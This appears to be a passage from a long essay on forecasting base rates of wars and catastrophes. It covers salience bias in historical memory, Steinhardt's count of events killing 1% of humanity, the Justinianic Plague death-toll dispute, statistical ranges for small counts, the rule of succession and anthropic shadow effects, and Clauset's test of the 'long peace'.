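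*Representing World History in the 21st Century* (Liu, Paez and colleagues, 2009) reports the same exercise, repeated between 2003 and 2006 with nearly 1,600 university students in twelve more countries, including China, India, Russia, Brazil, Turkey and East Timor. Students imagined giving a seminar and answered the question "What 7 events would you teach as the most important in World History?" They also named the five people born in the last thousand years who had the most impact, good or bad.

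Wars and other collective violence made up 48% of the events on average, ranging from 35% to 58% by country. Other political events averaged 27%. The Second World War was the most common answer in ten of the twelve countries, while the First World War came top in Turkey and the Iraq War in East Timor. On average, 72% of the events and 78% of the people came from the past hundred years. The ten most common answers in India, one of the world's oldest civilisations, included nothing earlier than the First World War.

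In *Hope in Africa?*, Cabecinhas, Liu and colleagues (2011) surveyed 301 students in Cape Verde and Mozambique. War and politics made up 56% of the events the students named, compared with 75% in the earlier survey, but most of this difference comes from how the researchers sorted the answers. They coded colonisation separately, and it made up another 18% or 19% of the events, compared with 2% in the earlier survey. With colonisation included, the totals are about 75% and 77%.

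The European evidence is about people rather than events. Bouchat, Cabecinhas and colleagues, in *Social Representations of European History by the European Youth*, surveyed 1,406 social science students in eleven countries. The figures the students considered most important in European history were mostly men connected with the Second World War, authoritarian rule, or conquest and empire. Religious figures, artists, scientists and philosophers ranked lower.

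Schools may not be mainly responsible for this. The attacks of 11 September 2001 were among the ten most common answers in nine of the twelve countries in the 2009 survey, and the Iraq War in eight, though both were too recent to have reached most school textbooks. In East Timor, where violence had repeatedly interrupted the students' education, 96% of the events came from the twentieth and twenty-first centuries. Liu and colleagues concluded that mass media and word of mouth explain the focus on recent events better than official education does. Forecasters correcting for taught history should therefore also correct for what people learned from television and their parents.

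### What textbook page counts show

Textbook page counts seem to offer a direct measure of how much schools exaggerate war. In an encyclopedia entry, *Textbooks, War and the Military in*, James Loewen examined *Triumph of the American Nation*, probably the best-selling US high school history textbook of the 1980s. About 17% of its text, or 150 pages, dealt with American military history, and Loewen considered this typical. *Do Textbooks Shape Attitudes Toward War?* (2022) mentions, without giving figures, an older count from the years after the First World War, in which the National Council for the Prevention of War found that textbooks discussed war more than humanitarian deeds and peacetime events.

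Whether 17% is too much depends on how much of American history was war. Between 1775 and 1986, when the book came out, the United States spent about 33 years fighting nine major wars, from the Revolutionary War to Vietnam. That is 16% of the period, so by this measure the textbook's coverage of war was almost exactly proportionate.

The match isn't robust, because the benchmark depends on which dates and wars are counted. Starting the period with the Jamestown colony in 1607 lowers the same nine wars' share to 9%, which makes 17% look far too high. Adding the Plains Indian Wars, and counting every year from the 1850s to 1890 as wartime, raises the share since 1775 to about 31%, which makes 17% look too low. Loewen also points out that textbooks left out almost all the Indian wars of the colonial and early national periods.

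The book's coverage varied much more from one war to another. The page counts in this table are Loewen's, and the years are roughly when Americans were fighting.

| War | Pages | Years | Pages per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revolutionary War | 15 | 8.4 | 1.8 |
| War of 1812 | 9 | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| Civil War | 29 | 4.0 | 7.3 |
| First World War | 17 | 1.6 | 10.6 |
| Second World War | 41 | 3.7 | 11.1 |
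| Korean War | 3 | 3.1 | 1.0 |
| Vietnam War | 12 | 7.9 | 1.5 |

A year of the Second World War got about eleven times as much space as a year of the Korean War. Someone who learned history from this book might forget Korea and think a typical war was like the Second World War. They would then underestimate the number of wars and overestimate their usual size. Many students don't remember much of either war. Loewen cites a 1987 finding that two-thirds of American seventeen-year-olds could not place the Civil War in the right half-century, and people who can't date a war can't tell how long the peace before it lasted.

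### From importance to frequency

The survey questions were about which events were important, not how often such events happen. A student can name the Second World War first while knowing that it happened only once. The form of the question also affects the answers, because a long peace is hard to list as one of seven events, even for someone who thinks it was the most important thing about a century.

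A second study by Cabecinhas and colleagues shows that how often students mention war depends on the question. When 822 students in five African countries were asked how they would begin the story of world history, 21% of the answers were about war and 28% were about human evolution. When the students were asked what had been most important in bringing the world to its present state, the share about war rose to 31%.

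The students also described the future they foresaw, which gives a rough check on whether remembering war leads people to expect it. In Congo, 44% of answers named war as the main influence on the present, the highest share of any country, but 9% predicted war, the lowest share. About half the Congolese answers foresaw peace and cooperation. This is weak evidence against a simple link between seeing the past as violent and expecting a violent future, because there were only five countries and many students seem to have written what they hoped for.

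A better study would measure people's estimates of frequency directly. Researchers would pick countries and periods at random, such as Denmark from 1825 to 1849, and ask people how likely it is that a war or revolution took place there. They would then check the historical record for the same periods. If salience bias affects judgments about history as the theory predicts, the average guess will be well above the true share of periods with a war or revolution. To test whether lessons cause the bias, the researchers could randomly assign some classes to a course built around events and others to one that spends equal time on every quarter-century. If both groups gave the same estimates afterwards, the lessons would probably not be the cause.

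### Forgotten disasters and calm lives

Forgetting disasters can also make the past look safer than it was. None of the twelve national top-ten lists in the 2009 survey includes the Black Death or the influenza pandemic of 1918, which by most estimates killed more people than the First World War. The Chinese list also omits the Great Chinese Famine. In Ukraine, however, 47% of students named the famine of 1932–1933. The Indian Ocean tsunami of 2004 made the top ten only in India and Indonesia, but some students could not have named it because the survey began more than a year before it happened.

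Students leave out famines and epidemics, perhaps because these have no battles and often no clear beginning. A count from memory could therefore include too many political breakdowns and too few episodes of mass death. Disasters that nobody recorded are a separate problem, because better recall cannot recover them.

People raised in calm, like the Americans in Cowen's bubble, may also take calm as normal. Tversky and Kahneman quote a similar observation from Robert Kates, who studied flood-plain management in the early 1960s. Kates found that managers seemed not to worry about losses larger than those from recent floods, and that people had trouble imagining a flood unlike any they had seen.

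Pachur's results make Cowen's argument more plausible. If people estimate risks from what has happened to those they know, someone in a stable country has almost no cases of upheaval to draw on. Family stories don't extend the sample far. Cabecinhas and colleagues cite research in which people who were asked about traumatic events in their families usually went back no further than their grandparents.

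A calm life is much weaker evidence of low risk than it feels. If the true hazard of a major upheaval were 1% a year, an American would still have a 67% chance of reaching forty without seeing one. At 0.2% a year, the chance would be 92%. Forty quiet years therefore favour the lower rate by only about 1.4 to 1, even though the higher rate is five times as large. Asking millions of other Americans of the same age adds almost nothing, because they lived through the same forty years in the same country.

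The same person can hold both biases, thinking of history as one war after another and of the present as an exception to it. That person will probably overestimate how often governments fell in the nineteenth century, but may underestimate the chance that their own government falls in the next thirty years. With AI, people also have no past case to remember. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that when an event seems unique, people judge its likelihood by whether they can think of a story that leads to it. They consider the event nearly impossible if no story comes to mind, and likely if one is especially compelling.

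### Drawing periods at random

Telling people about the bias doesn't seem to help. Lichtenstein and colleagues explained to one group of students that people overestimate how common vivid and well-publicised deaths are, and asked them not to let this affect their answers. The group did no better than before. In a follow-up, students saw earlier wrong answers and tried to improve them. Those who had the full explanation came closer to the truth 54% of the time, and those without it 52%. A forecaster therefore needs a procedure that works even if they are biased.

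Random sampling is a good correction because a quiet decade has the same chance of selection as a famous one. Before looking anything up, the forecaster writes down every relevant event that comes to mind and guesses what share of periods had one. The forecaster then lists all the places and periods in question, draws some at random, and records whether each had such an event, using a rule fixed in advance. Finally, the forecaster compares the sampled share with the guess and checks which events were missing from the remembered list.

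A small example can draw its sample from 100 country-decades, covering ten western European countries in each decade of the twentieth century. The countries, numbered from 0 to 9, are Britain, Denmark, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Portugal, Spain, Sweden and Switzerland, with West Germany standing for Germany after 1949. An event is a coup, revolution, civil war or foreign invasion that drives the national government from power in all or most of the country. The digits of pi, taken in pairs, can select the sample, with the first digit giving the country and the second the decade. The first pair, 31, selects Germany in the 1910s, and the second, 41, selects Italy in the 1910s. Repeated pairs are skipped.

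The first twenty draws include Switzerland four times, Sweden three times and the Netherlands three times, all without an event. Two of the twenty draws, or 10%, had an event: Germany in the 1910s, because of the revolution of November 1918, and Portugal in the 1920s, because of the military coup of 1926. With so few draws, a standard 95% confidence interval is wide, running from about 1% to 32%.

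The twenty draws also include Germany in the 1930s, which counts as a "no" because President Hindenburg appointed Hitler chancellor legally. Many people would find that answer absurd. They could reasonably write a broader rule, but they would have to apply it to all twenty draws. Making an exception only for Hitler would again let an event's fame affect the count.

This set of cases is small enough to score in full, and 11 of the 100 country-decades have an event. The number rises to 14 if the rule also covers Hitler's appointment, Mussolini's in 1922 and the fall of the French Fourth Republic in 1958. To show why the correction matters, the next table compares these results with two invented guesses, one from a person who remembers mainly wars and dictators and one from a Swiss person who relies on family experience. The table assumes that decades are independent, so a rate of 11% per decade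 gives 1 − 0.89³, or about 30%, over thirty years.

| Source of the estimate | Share of country-decades with an event | Chance of at least one in thirty years |
|---|---|---|
| Remembered wars and dictators (invented) | 40% | 78% |
| Swiss family experience (invented) | 2% | 6% |
| Twenty random draws | 10% | 27% |
| Full count | 11% | 30% |

The correction lowers the first person's estimate by more than half and raises the second person's fivefold. It would probably also add events to both lists, since few people outside Portugal and Spain are likely to remember the coups there in 1926 and 1923.

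The full count also shows a weakness of the method. Five of the eleven events were part of the Second World War in the 1940s, so they were hardly independent. The sample included the 1940s twice, but only for Sweden and Portugal, which were both neutral, so it missed the war completely. Its result was close to the true share partly by luck. Counting each country equally also gives Denmark as much weight as Germany, which makes sense for a question about governments but not for one about how many people lived through a collapse.

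Finding rare events takes far more draws. If an event occurs in one country-decade out of a hundred, twenty draws from a long list will miss it about 82% of the time, and it takes about 300 draws for a 95% chance of including it at least once. For something as rare as a catastrophe that kills 1% of the world's population, searching the whole record is more practical.

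## Counting past catastrophes and turning the count into a probability

In *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, searched the whole historical record. He took Wikipedia's lists of wars, famines, epidemics, natural disasters, and slavery and other forced labour, merged them with a short program, and divided each death toll by the world's population in the year the event began. He left out genocides because many happened during wars and the war tolls already include their victims. He also left out technological disasters because they killed far fewer people.

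The post uses two thresholds. The looser one includes any event that killed at least 0.1% of humanity, however long it lasted, and 85 events meet it: 33 wars, 28 famines, 15 epidemics, 6 cases of forced labour and 3 natural disasters. Today 0.1% would be about 8 million people, so Covid-19 would qualify. The stricter one includes only events that killed at least 1% of humanity and lasted less than a decade, and 17 events meet it. Steinhardt's draft of the post, *Base Rates for Catastrophe*, lists them all.

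| Event | Years | Deaths (millions) | Share of humanity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qin wars of unification, China | 230–221 BCE | 2 | 1.0% |
| Plague of Justinian | 541–549 | 39 | 14.9% |
| An Lushan Rebellion, China | 755–763 | 13 | 4.6% |
| Great Famine, Europe | 1315–1317 | 8 | 1.7% |
| Chinese famine | 1333–1337 | 6 | 1.3% |
| Black Death | 1346–1353 | 122 | 27.2% |
| Smallpox in Mexico | 1519–1520 | 6 | 1.3% |
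| Cocoliztli epidemic, Mexico | 1545–1548 | 9 | 1.7% |
| Deccan famine, India | 1630–1632 | 7 | 1.4% |
| Bengal famine | 1769–1773 | 10 | 1.2% |
| Chalisa famine, India | 1783–1784 | 11 | 1.2% |
| Doji bara famine, India | 1789–1793 | 11 | 1.2% |
| Famines in India, China, Brazil and elsewhere | 1876–1879 | 17 | 1.2% |
| Famines in east-central China | 1907–1911 | 22 | 1.3% |
| First World War | 1914–1918 | 20 | 1.1% |
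| Influenza pandemic | 1918–1920 | 41 | 2.2% |
| Second World War | 1939–1945 | 70 | 3.1% |

The text of the post gives five wars, eight famines and four epidemics, but the list has four wars and five epidemics. The total is 17 either way.

Since 1500 there have been 51 events above the looser threshold and 11 above the strict one. Steinhardt gives the rates as 0.11 and 0.02 a year. Dividing the counts by the 523 years from 1500 to 2023 gives 0.098 and 0.021, so Steinhardt's second rate is right but the first is slightly too high. At 0.021 a year, the chance of at least one event above the strict threshold in the next 25 years is 1 − exp(−0.021 × 25), or about 41%.

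### Missing, merged and double-counted events

The early part of the record is clearly incomplete. Steinhardt suspects reporting bias because the rate of catastrophes seems to jump in the 1500s and again in the 1900s. Even famines seem to become more common, although better technology should have made them rarer. Of the 80 events since 1 CE, 29 happened before 1500, which is about one every fifty years, compared with about one every ten years after 1500.

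The locations of the catastrophes on the strict list also suggest that records are missing. Of the eleven catastrophes since 1500, four happened in India and a fifth happened partly there, but none of the six before 1500 did. Monsoons failed in the Middle Ages too, and a large share of the world's people already lived in India. Probably nobody recorded the deaths, or the records have not survived.

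Starting in 1500 avoids much of this problem but excludes the two deadliest events on the list. Steinhardt also picked the date after seeing where the rate jumped, which is a reason to check how much the answer depends on that choice.

| Count starts in | Strict catastrophes | Rate per year | Chance over 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 CE | 16 | 0.8% | 18% |
| 1000 | 14 | 1.4% | 29% |
| 1500 | 11 | 2.1% | 41% |
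| 1600 | 9 | 2.1% | 41% |
| 1700 | 8 | 2.5% | 46% |
| 1800 | 5 | 2.2% | 43% |
| 1900 | 4 | 3.3% | 56% |

Any starting date from 1500 to 1800 gives much the same rate, which is reassuring. A count starting in 1950 would include no events, and we would need a separate test to tell whether that reflects a lower risk.

Disputed death tolls are harder to deal with. Eight of the eleven modern catastrophes killed between 1.1% and 1.4% of humanity, so a small error can decide whether an event reaches the 1% threshold. An older table in the draft gives the First World War 18 million deaths instead of 20 million, or 0.99% of the 1.82 billion people alive in 1914, which would take it off the list. The influenza pandemic would also drop out at 17 million, one of the lowest estimates in common use. The Great Chinese Famine misses the list at 29 million deaths but would qualify at 29.7 million, and historians'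 estimates range from about 15 million to 55 million. If all the true tolls were a third lower than the listed ones, only the Second World War, the influenza pandemic and the cocoliztli epidemic would be left, and the 25-year chance would fall to 13%.

The count also depends on how historians group events. The entry for 1876–1879 combines famines on several continents, and perhaps none of them would have reached 1% alone. Grouping has the opposite effect in the older table, which combines four famines in China between 1810 and 1849 that killed 45 million people. The combined entry is too slow for the strict list, but if the deaths were divided evenly among the four famines, the first alone killed about 1.1% of humanity.

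The Taiping Rebellion is missing because it lasted fourteen years. It killed about 28 million people, so if the deaths were spread evenly, 20 million people, or 1.6% of humanity, died in any ten years of it. Before counting, a forecaster has to decide whether a catastrophe must end within a decade or only has to kill more than 1% of the world within one.

Wars, famines and epidemics also overlap. Steinhardt notes that the list of 85 includes the Taiping Rebellion twice, once as a war and once as a famine. The Second Sino-Japanese War just misses the strict list at 0.9%. A slightly higher death toll would add it as a separate catastrophe, even though most of its dead are usually also counted in the Second World War.

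With reasonable choices on all these points, the strict count since 1500 could be as low as 9, if we exclude the First World War and the influenza pandemic, or as high as 14, if we include the Great Chinese Famine, the Taiping Rebellion and the first of the four Chinese famines. The chance of such a catastrophe in a 25-year period would then be between 35% and 49%.

### The dispute over the Justinianic Plague

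Old records can exaggerate deaths as well as omit them. The death toll for the An Lushan Rebellion, for example, depends on Chinese tax registers whose totals collapsed partly because officials could no longer count people. The most important dispute for Steinhardt's list is over the Plague of Justinian, which reached the Mediterranean in 541, because it is one of two events on the list with a death toll above 10% of humanity.

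*Modeling the Justinianic Plague* (White and Mordechai, 2020) reports that historians who think this plague was devastating put the deaths at 15 to 100 million within a few years. Steinhardt's figure of 39 million seems to be the geometric mean of those two numbers, since √(15 × 100) ≈ 38.7. The geometric mean is a sensible way to average estimates that differ so much, but both estimates come from one side of the dispute.

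More recently, however, Mordechai, Eisenberg and colleagues (2019), in *The Justinianic Plague*, examined eight kinds of evidence, from laws and coins to pollen and ancient DNA, and concluded that none of them supports tens of millions of deaths. *Did the Justinianic Plague kill millions of people in antiquity?* (Mordechai, 2020) describes their method. They first read the ancient texts that mention any of the plague's eighteen waves, counted the words about the disease and noted how many symptoms each author described. Most of these authors wrote very little about the plague, and most surviving texts from the period don't mention it.

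The researchers then looked for a break in other records around 541. Egyptians kept writing papyri, people around the Mediterranean kept putting up inscriptions, and coins circulated in similar quantities. Graves holding more than one body became more common, but the rise began well before the plague. Cereal pollen in lake beds didn't change, which suggests farmers planted as before. Mordechai accepts that some cities had major outbreaks, but thinks many others did not.

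The Cambridge historian Peter Sarris replied in 2021. In a summary published by the University of Cambridge, he objects to judging a plague by how much was written about it. He finds it far more telling that the historian Procopius interrupted a vast military history to describe the plague in Constantinople. Sarris also reads the laws differently. In March 542 Justinian issued a law to support the banks, written amid the "encircling presence of death", and in 544 he tried to cap wages because workers were taking advantage of a labour shortage. The government also issued lightweight gold coins, the first time it had reduced their weight since introducing the currency in the fourth century.

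These laws and coins are good evidence of a crisis, but they can't show whether 5% or 50% of the population died. The sceptics' evidence has a similar weakness, because coins and inscriptions measure activity, and survivors might have kept minting coins and carving inscriptions. It would be useful to check whether the same measures show a clear break at the Black Death, which nobody doubts killed tens of millions.

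Newer work hasn't settled the death toll either. White and Mordechai built mathematical models of an outbreak in Constantinople, assuming a population of 500,000. With the most likely values for transmission by rats and fleas, the models produced more deaths than the higher historical estimates, but in a shorter outbreak than Procopius described. Small changes to the assumptions produced very different epidemics, so a terrible year in the capital is weak evidence of what happened in other cities.

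*Genetic Evidence of Yersinia pestis from the First Pandemic* (Adapa, Hendrix and colleagues, 2025) reports DNA of the plague bacterium from five people in a mass grave of about 230 at Jerash, in modern Jordan. The geneticist Rays Jiang believes the grave was full within days (Michigan Public, 2026). The grave confirms a deadly outbreak in one city, but it dates from about 550 to 660, so the victims may have died in a later wave than the one on Steinhardt's list.

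*Four New Horsemen of an Apocalypse?* cites a lower estimate of 5.6 million deaths in the first wave, based on 20% mortality across the Byzantine empire. That implies the empire had only 28 million people, so if the estimate is right, many of Steinhardt's 39 million deaths must have occurred elsewhere. The next table shows how each figure would affect the list, using Steinhardt's world population of 261 million.

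| Deaths in the first outbreak | Share of humanity | Reaches 1%? | Reaches 10%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 38% | Yes | Yes |
| 39 million | 15% | Yes | Yes |
| 15 million | 6% | Yes | No |
| 5.6 million | 2% | Yes | No |
| Under 2.6 million | Under 1% | No | No |

The dispute matters a great deal for the rate of events that kill 10% of humanity. Two such events since 1 CE give a rate of about 0.10% a year and a 25-year chance of 2.4%. If the Justinianic Plague killed fewer than 26 million people, only the Black Death is left and both figures halve. The dispute does not affect the rate of 2.1% a year, because that count starts in 1500. Removing one of the eleven events in that count would lower the 25-year chance only from 41% to 38%.

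Estimates for other ancient epidemics may also need revision. *Comparative SIR/SEIR modeling of the Antonine Plague in Rome* describes a similar disagreement about that second-century epidemic, which lasted fifteen years and is therefore too long for the strict list whatever its death toll.

### The range around a small count

Even a perfect list would leave the rate uncertain, because eleven catastrophes is a small sample. We could see eleven in 523 years by chance if the true rate were 1.5% a year, which would produce about eight on average, or 3%, which would produce about sixteen.

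To turn this uncertainty into a range, a statistician needs a starting assumption about which rates are plausible. A common choice is the Jeffreys prior, which assumes very little about the rate and gives the same answer in events per year as in years per event. For a count like this one, it has the same effect as adding half an event to the total. The rate then follows a gamma distribution with a shape of 11.5 and 523 years of exposure, and 95% of that distribution lies between 1.1% and 3.6% a year.

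We can roughly check both ends of the range. At the low end, 1.1% a year, the expected number of catastrophes since 1500 is about six, and the chance of eleven or more is only about 4%. At the high end, 3.6% a year, the expected number is nineteen, and eleven or fewer would be about as unlikely. Over 25 years, these rates give a 24% to 60% chance of at least one catastrophe, with a central estimate of 41%.

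The true range is probably wider, because this calculation assumes that catastrophes are independent, and some on the list probably were not. Troop movements in the First World War helped to spread influenza, and both Mexican epidemics followed the Spanish conquest. The starting dates also cluster, with four of the eleven between 1907 and 1939, three between 1769 and 1789, and none in the 139 years after 1630. If one cause can produce several catastrophes, these eleven give less information about the rate than eleven independent ones would.

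If the two Mexican epidemics count as one episode, the Chalisa and Doji bara famines as another, and the First World War and the influenza pandemic as a third, there are eight episodes, averaging about 1.4 catastrophes each. The same method gives a range of 0.7% to 2.9% a year for episodes, or 1.0% to 4.0% for catastrophes. Even this range is too narrow, because it treats the 1.4 average as known. Grouping all starts within thirty years of each other leaves five episodes and widens the range for catastrophes to between 0.8% and 4.6%.

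Clustering also lowers the central estimate. If the eleven catastrophes in 523 years are grouped into eight episodes instead of treated as independent events, the chance that at least one begins within 25 years falls from 41% to 32%. The average number of catastrophes stays the same, but a forecaster should expect longer calm periods and a greater risk of a second disaster once the first has begun.

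A simpler check is to divide the years since 1500 into 21 periods of 25 years. A strict catastrophe began in eight of them, or 38%. That is between the two estimates, so we can't tell from the data how much the catastrophes clustered. This is a good reason to answer "roughly 30% to 40%, and quite possibly well outside that" rather than 41%.

### Catastrophes that kill 10% or more

Steinhardt found that the frequency of catastrophes killing more than 1% of humanity roughly follows Zipf's law: those that kill at least ten times as large a share are about ten times as rare. If catastrophes that kill at least 1% occur at a rate of 0.02 a year, those that kill at least 10% should occur at 0.002 a year, or once in five centuries. That gives a chance of about 5% over 25 years.

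The pattern is easy to test against the list. If it held exactly, half of all strict catastrophes would have killed at least 2% of humanity, and a tenth would have killed at least 10%.

| Share killed | All 17: actual | All 17: predicted | Since 1500: actual | Since 1500: predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1% | 17 | 17 | 11 | 11 |
| At least 2% | 5 | 8.5 | 2 | 5.5 |
| At least 3% | 4 | 5.7 | 1 | 3.7 |
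| At least 10% | 2 | 1.7 | 0 | 1.1 |

For the full list, the law's prediction fits the largest catastrophes well, but only because the list includes the Black Death and the Plague of Justinian. Since 1500, large catastrophes have been rarer than the law predicts. If each catastrophe had a 50% chance of reaching 2%, the chance of seeing two or fewer that large among eleven would be about 3%. The figure of 0.002 a year therefore combines a rate from after 1500 with a severity pattern that depends heavily on earlier events.

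The milder early disasters are the most likely to have left no record, as with the ancient crises in CrisisDB, so the list's ratio of huge events to ordinary ones is probably too high.

The biggest events are less likely to be missing from the historical record, so a forecaster can reasonably count them over the whole Common Era. The next table compares this direct count with the estimate from the severity pattern. The ranges again use the Jeffreys prior, and the first row assumes that the tenfold ratio is exactly right.

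| Method for 10% catastrophes | Rate per year | Chance over 25 years | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-tenth of the 1% rate | 0.2% | 5% | 3–9% |
| Two events since 1 CE | 0.10% | 2.4% | 0.5–8% |
| Black Death only | 0.05% | 1.2% | 0.1–6% |

Based on the direct counts, 5% seems too high, but it is inside or close to all three ranges. An estimate of 1% to 5% is about as precise as the historical record can support.

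Projecting the pattern to still larger events is riskier. It already fails for smaller ones, since it predicts 0.2 fast events of at least 0.1% a year and the observed rate is 0.08. Steinhardt suggests two explanations. Smaller disasters may be underreported, in which case the pattern could still be sound. Or severity may follow a log-normal distribution, in which frequency falls faster and faster as events get larger. In that case, projecting the pattern up from 1% will overstate the chance of the worst events.

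The pattern must break down somewhere, though the list of past catastrophes doesn't show where. If it held for even the deadliest events, one that kills everyone would be ten times as rare as one that kills 10%, or one in 5,000 years. Steinhardt notes that species in the fossil record last about a million years on average. Humans would then face two hundred times the normal risk of extinction, with no reason to think so except the extrapolation itself.

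A projection also assumes that larger disasters are bigger versions of smaller ones. The two events above 10% were outbreaks of the same bacterium, which doctors can now treat with antibiotics, while most of those near 1% were famines. A large nuclear war or an engineered pathogen might kill in ways that none of the seventeen did. The slope of the line between famines and plague has little bearing on how likely such a war or pathogen is.

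### Events that have never happened

A forecaster who has no past cases at all gets a rate of zero, which is obviously wrong for anything that could happen. The oldest remedy is the rule of succession, which the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace illustrated with the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow. It starts by treating every possible yearly chance, from 0% to 100%, as equally plausible. After n years without the event, the chance that it happens next year is:

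P = 1 ÷ (n + 2)

After n years without a catastrophe, the chance of at least one in the next m years is m ÷ (n + m + 1). This is lower than the result of compounding the first year's chance, because each further quiet year would lower the estimate for the years after it.

To use the formula, a forecaster has to choose when the n years began. In the next table, the event is an AI-caused catastrophe that kills at least 1% of humanity, which hasn't happened, and the forecast is made at the end of 2026.

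| Count starts with | Years without the event | Chance next year | Chance over 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first *Homo sapiens* | About 300,000 | 0.0003% | 0.008% |
| The Dartmouth workshop that named the field, 1956 | 70 | 1.4% | 26% |
| The release of ChatGPT, 2022 | 4 | 17% | 83% |

The lowest and highest 25-year figures differ by a factor of 10,000, even though they rest on the same facts. The lowest is useless because it counts the Stone Age, when AI could not have killed anyone. The highest assumes that earlier AI systems are no guide at all, and the same method would have given an even higher figure a week after ChatGPT came out. Counting from 1956 gives a figure between the two, but for most of the seventy years since then, no AI system could have caused such a catastrophe.

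The prior, or starting assumption about rates, also matters much more when the count is zero. It hardly changed the result with eleven events, but with none and a 1956 starting date, Laplace's prior gives 26% over 25 years, about twice the 14% from the Jeffreys prior.

Counting cases instead of years doesn't solve the problem. Steinhardt points out that people have developed many technologies and none has directly caused a catastrophe on this scale. The rule would give a new technology about a 4.5% chance of directly causing one if there have been 20 comparable technologies and 0.5% if there have been 200, but there is no agreed list of comparable technologies.

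The record of a new threat is more useful for setting an upper limit on its probability than for making a central estimate. If an event has a constant yearly rate and hasn't happened in n years, rates above about 3 ÷ n are hard to believe, because a rate that high would leave only a 5% chance, exp(−3), of n years without the event. After seventy years the limit is about 4% a year. But if the danger has grown only recently, the early quiet years are not evidence about the current rate, and the limit is too low. For a central estimate, it is usually better to start from a wider class that does have events, such as mass death from any cause, and then ask how much the new threat might add.

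The risk of extinction is also hard to estimate from history because people can look back only on a past that humans survived. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) gives the example of a supervolcanic eruption like that of Toba in Sumatra, about 74,000 years ago. Suppose such an eruption has a 50% chance of occurring in a million years of human evolution, and humans have a 10% chance of surviving one.

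Now imagine 1,000 planets like this. The eruption occurs on 500 of them, and people survive on 50. The other 500 have no eruption. That leaves 550 planets with people on them, and only 50 of these, or 9%, have an eruption in their past. Scientists who took the frequency on inhabited planets as the risk would put it at 9% when it is really 50%, an underestimate by a factor of 5.5. The general formula for this factor, where P is the chance of the disaster and Q the chance of surviving it, is:

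factor = (1 − P + P × Q) ÷ Q

As Q approaches zero, the factor grows without limit, so a long past without extinction is no evidence that a disaster nobody could survive is rare. But for an event that kills 1% of humanity, the chance that someone survives to record it is practically 100%, and the factor is about 1. Steinhardt's rates for wars, famines and epidemics therefore don't need this correction.

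Ćirković and colleagues think the problem affects hazards whose frequency scientists know mainly from traces on Earth, such as asteroid craters and volcanic ash. It matters much less when the evidence comes from beyond Earth. For example, astronomers can estimate the risk of a collision with a black hole by studying the stars around the Sun, and that estimate does not depend on whether Earth has been lucky.

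The same reasoning undermines a well-known argument about particle accelerators. In 1983 the physicists Piet Hut and Martin Rees considered whether a high-energy experiment could start a collapse of the vacuum that would destroy the planet. They found this implausible partly because cosmic rays have produced more violent collisions for about 4.5 billion years without destroying the Earth or the Moon. But if such a collision had destroyed the Earth, nobody would be here to consider the question.

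Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*, got around this problem by using the Earth's age. If cosmic disasters of this kind were common, most surviving observers would live on planets that formed early, before a disaster had time to reach them. The Earth formed fairly late. Ćirković and colleagues report that this implies the vacuum collapses somewhere in the Milky Way less than once in a billion years.

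Extinctions of other species provide another check, since people can observe them but could not observe their own. The fossil average of one extinction per species per million years would give humans a 0.0025% chance of extinction in the next 25 years. This estimate is still partly subject to the bias, because a disaster that wiped out nearly all animals would have removed humanity's ancestors too. It also reflects mainly natural causes. Neither fossils nor the age of the Earth helps much in estimating the risk from dangers that humans create.

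## Testing whether the rate of catastrophe has changed

No event since the Second World War has killed 1% of humanity, and a forecaster has to decide how much weight to give that fact. The record since 1500 implies a 41% chance of such a catastrophe over 25 years. Using only the 77 years from 1950 to 2026, with a Jeffreys prior, lowers the chance to about 13%.

If we use the whole record, we have to assume that the famines of Mughal India are a guide to the 2030s. Using only the recent calm years avoids that assumption but leaves out every event, and the 95% range then runs from almost zero to 56%. That range includes the older figure of 41%, so we can't rule it out from the recent years alone.

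Eleven strict catastrophes began between 1500 and 1949, or 2.4% a year. If that rate had not changed, the chance of 77 years without one would be exp(−0.0244 × 77), or about 15%. The list also has a gap of 139 years after 1630, long before antibiotics or the United Nations. The recent calm is therefore only modest evidence for a lower rate. Even if catastrophes had become impossible, the calm would be less than seven times as likely as under the old rate.

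### The dispute over the decline of war

The best-known case that the world has become safer is *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), by the psychologist Steven Pinker. He argued that many kinds of violence, from murder to war between great powers, have declined over the centuries, partly because humanism and empathy have spread. The years since 1945 are important to his argument. The historian John Lewis Gaddis called them the "long peace" in 1986 because the superpowers had not fought each other.

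The political scientist Bear Braumoeller objected that almost none of the data analysis behind this view allowed for chance. Even if the underlying risk of war never changes, some decades will have fewer wars than others. He argued in *Reasons for Skepticism, Part II*, a chapter of his book *Only the Dead*, that a quiet period is evidence of change only if it is quieter than chance would usually make it.

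The computer scientist Aaron Clauset, in *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars* (2018), tried to measure how quiet that would have to be. He started from a model that the English scientist Lewis Fry Richardson proposed in the 1940s, in which new wars begin at a constant rate and their sizes follow a power law. For the 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003, a new war began every 1.91 years on average. Above about 7,000 battle deaths, the probability of a war with x deaths was proportional to:

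x^(−1.53)

With that exponent, a war at least ten times as large is only about 3.4 times as rare. In *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019), Clauset illustrates such a distribution by imagining that Americans' heights followed a power law with the same average as now. About 180 million people would be 17 centimetres tall, and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building. Anyone walking past them in a line would see long runs of tiny people and might wrongly conclude that giants had died out.

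Clauset defined a large war as one in the top quarter by size, with at least 26,625 battle deaths. Nineteen occurred from 1823 to 1939, or one every 6.2 years, and five from 1940 to 2003, or one every 12.8 years. The later period makes up 35% of the years, so if the rate never changed, each of the 24 large wars had that chance of falling in it. With a constant rate, the chance of five or fewer large wars in the later period is about 10%.

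That calculation assumes 1940 was chosen in advance as the dividing date, but it wasn't. Clauset instead tested how often a similar calm would appear by chance anywhere in the two centuries. He kept the starting dates of the 95 wars, gave each war a size drawn at random from the real sizes, and repeated this many times. In the simulated histories, 62% had a stretch at least as long and as peaceful as the one after 1940, and about 11% had a run as violent as 1914–1939. He also found that the post-war pace would have to continue for another 100 to 140 years to become statistically distinguishable from chance. If no large war happened anywhere after 2003, the wait would be only a few decades shorter.

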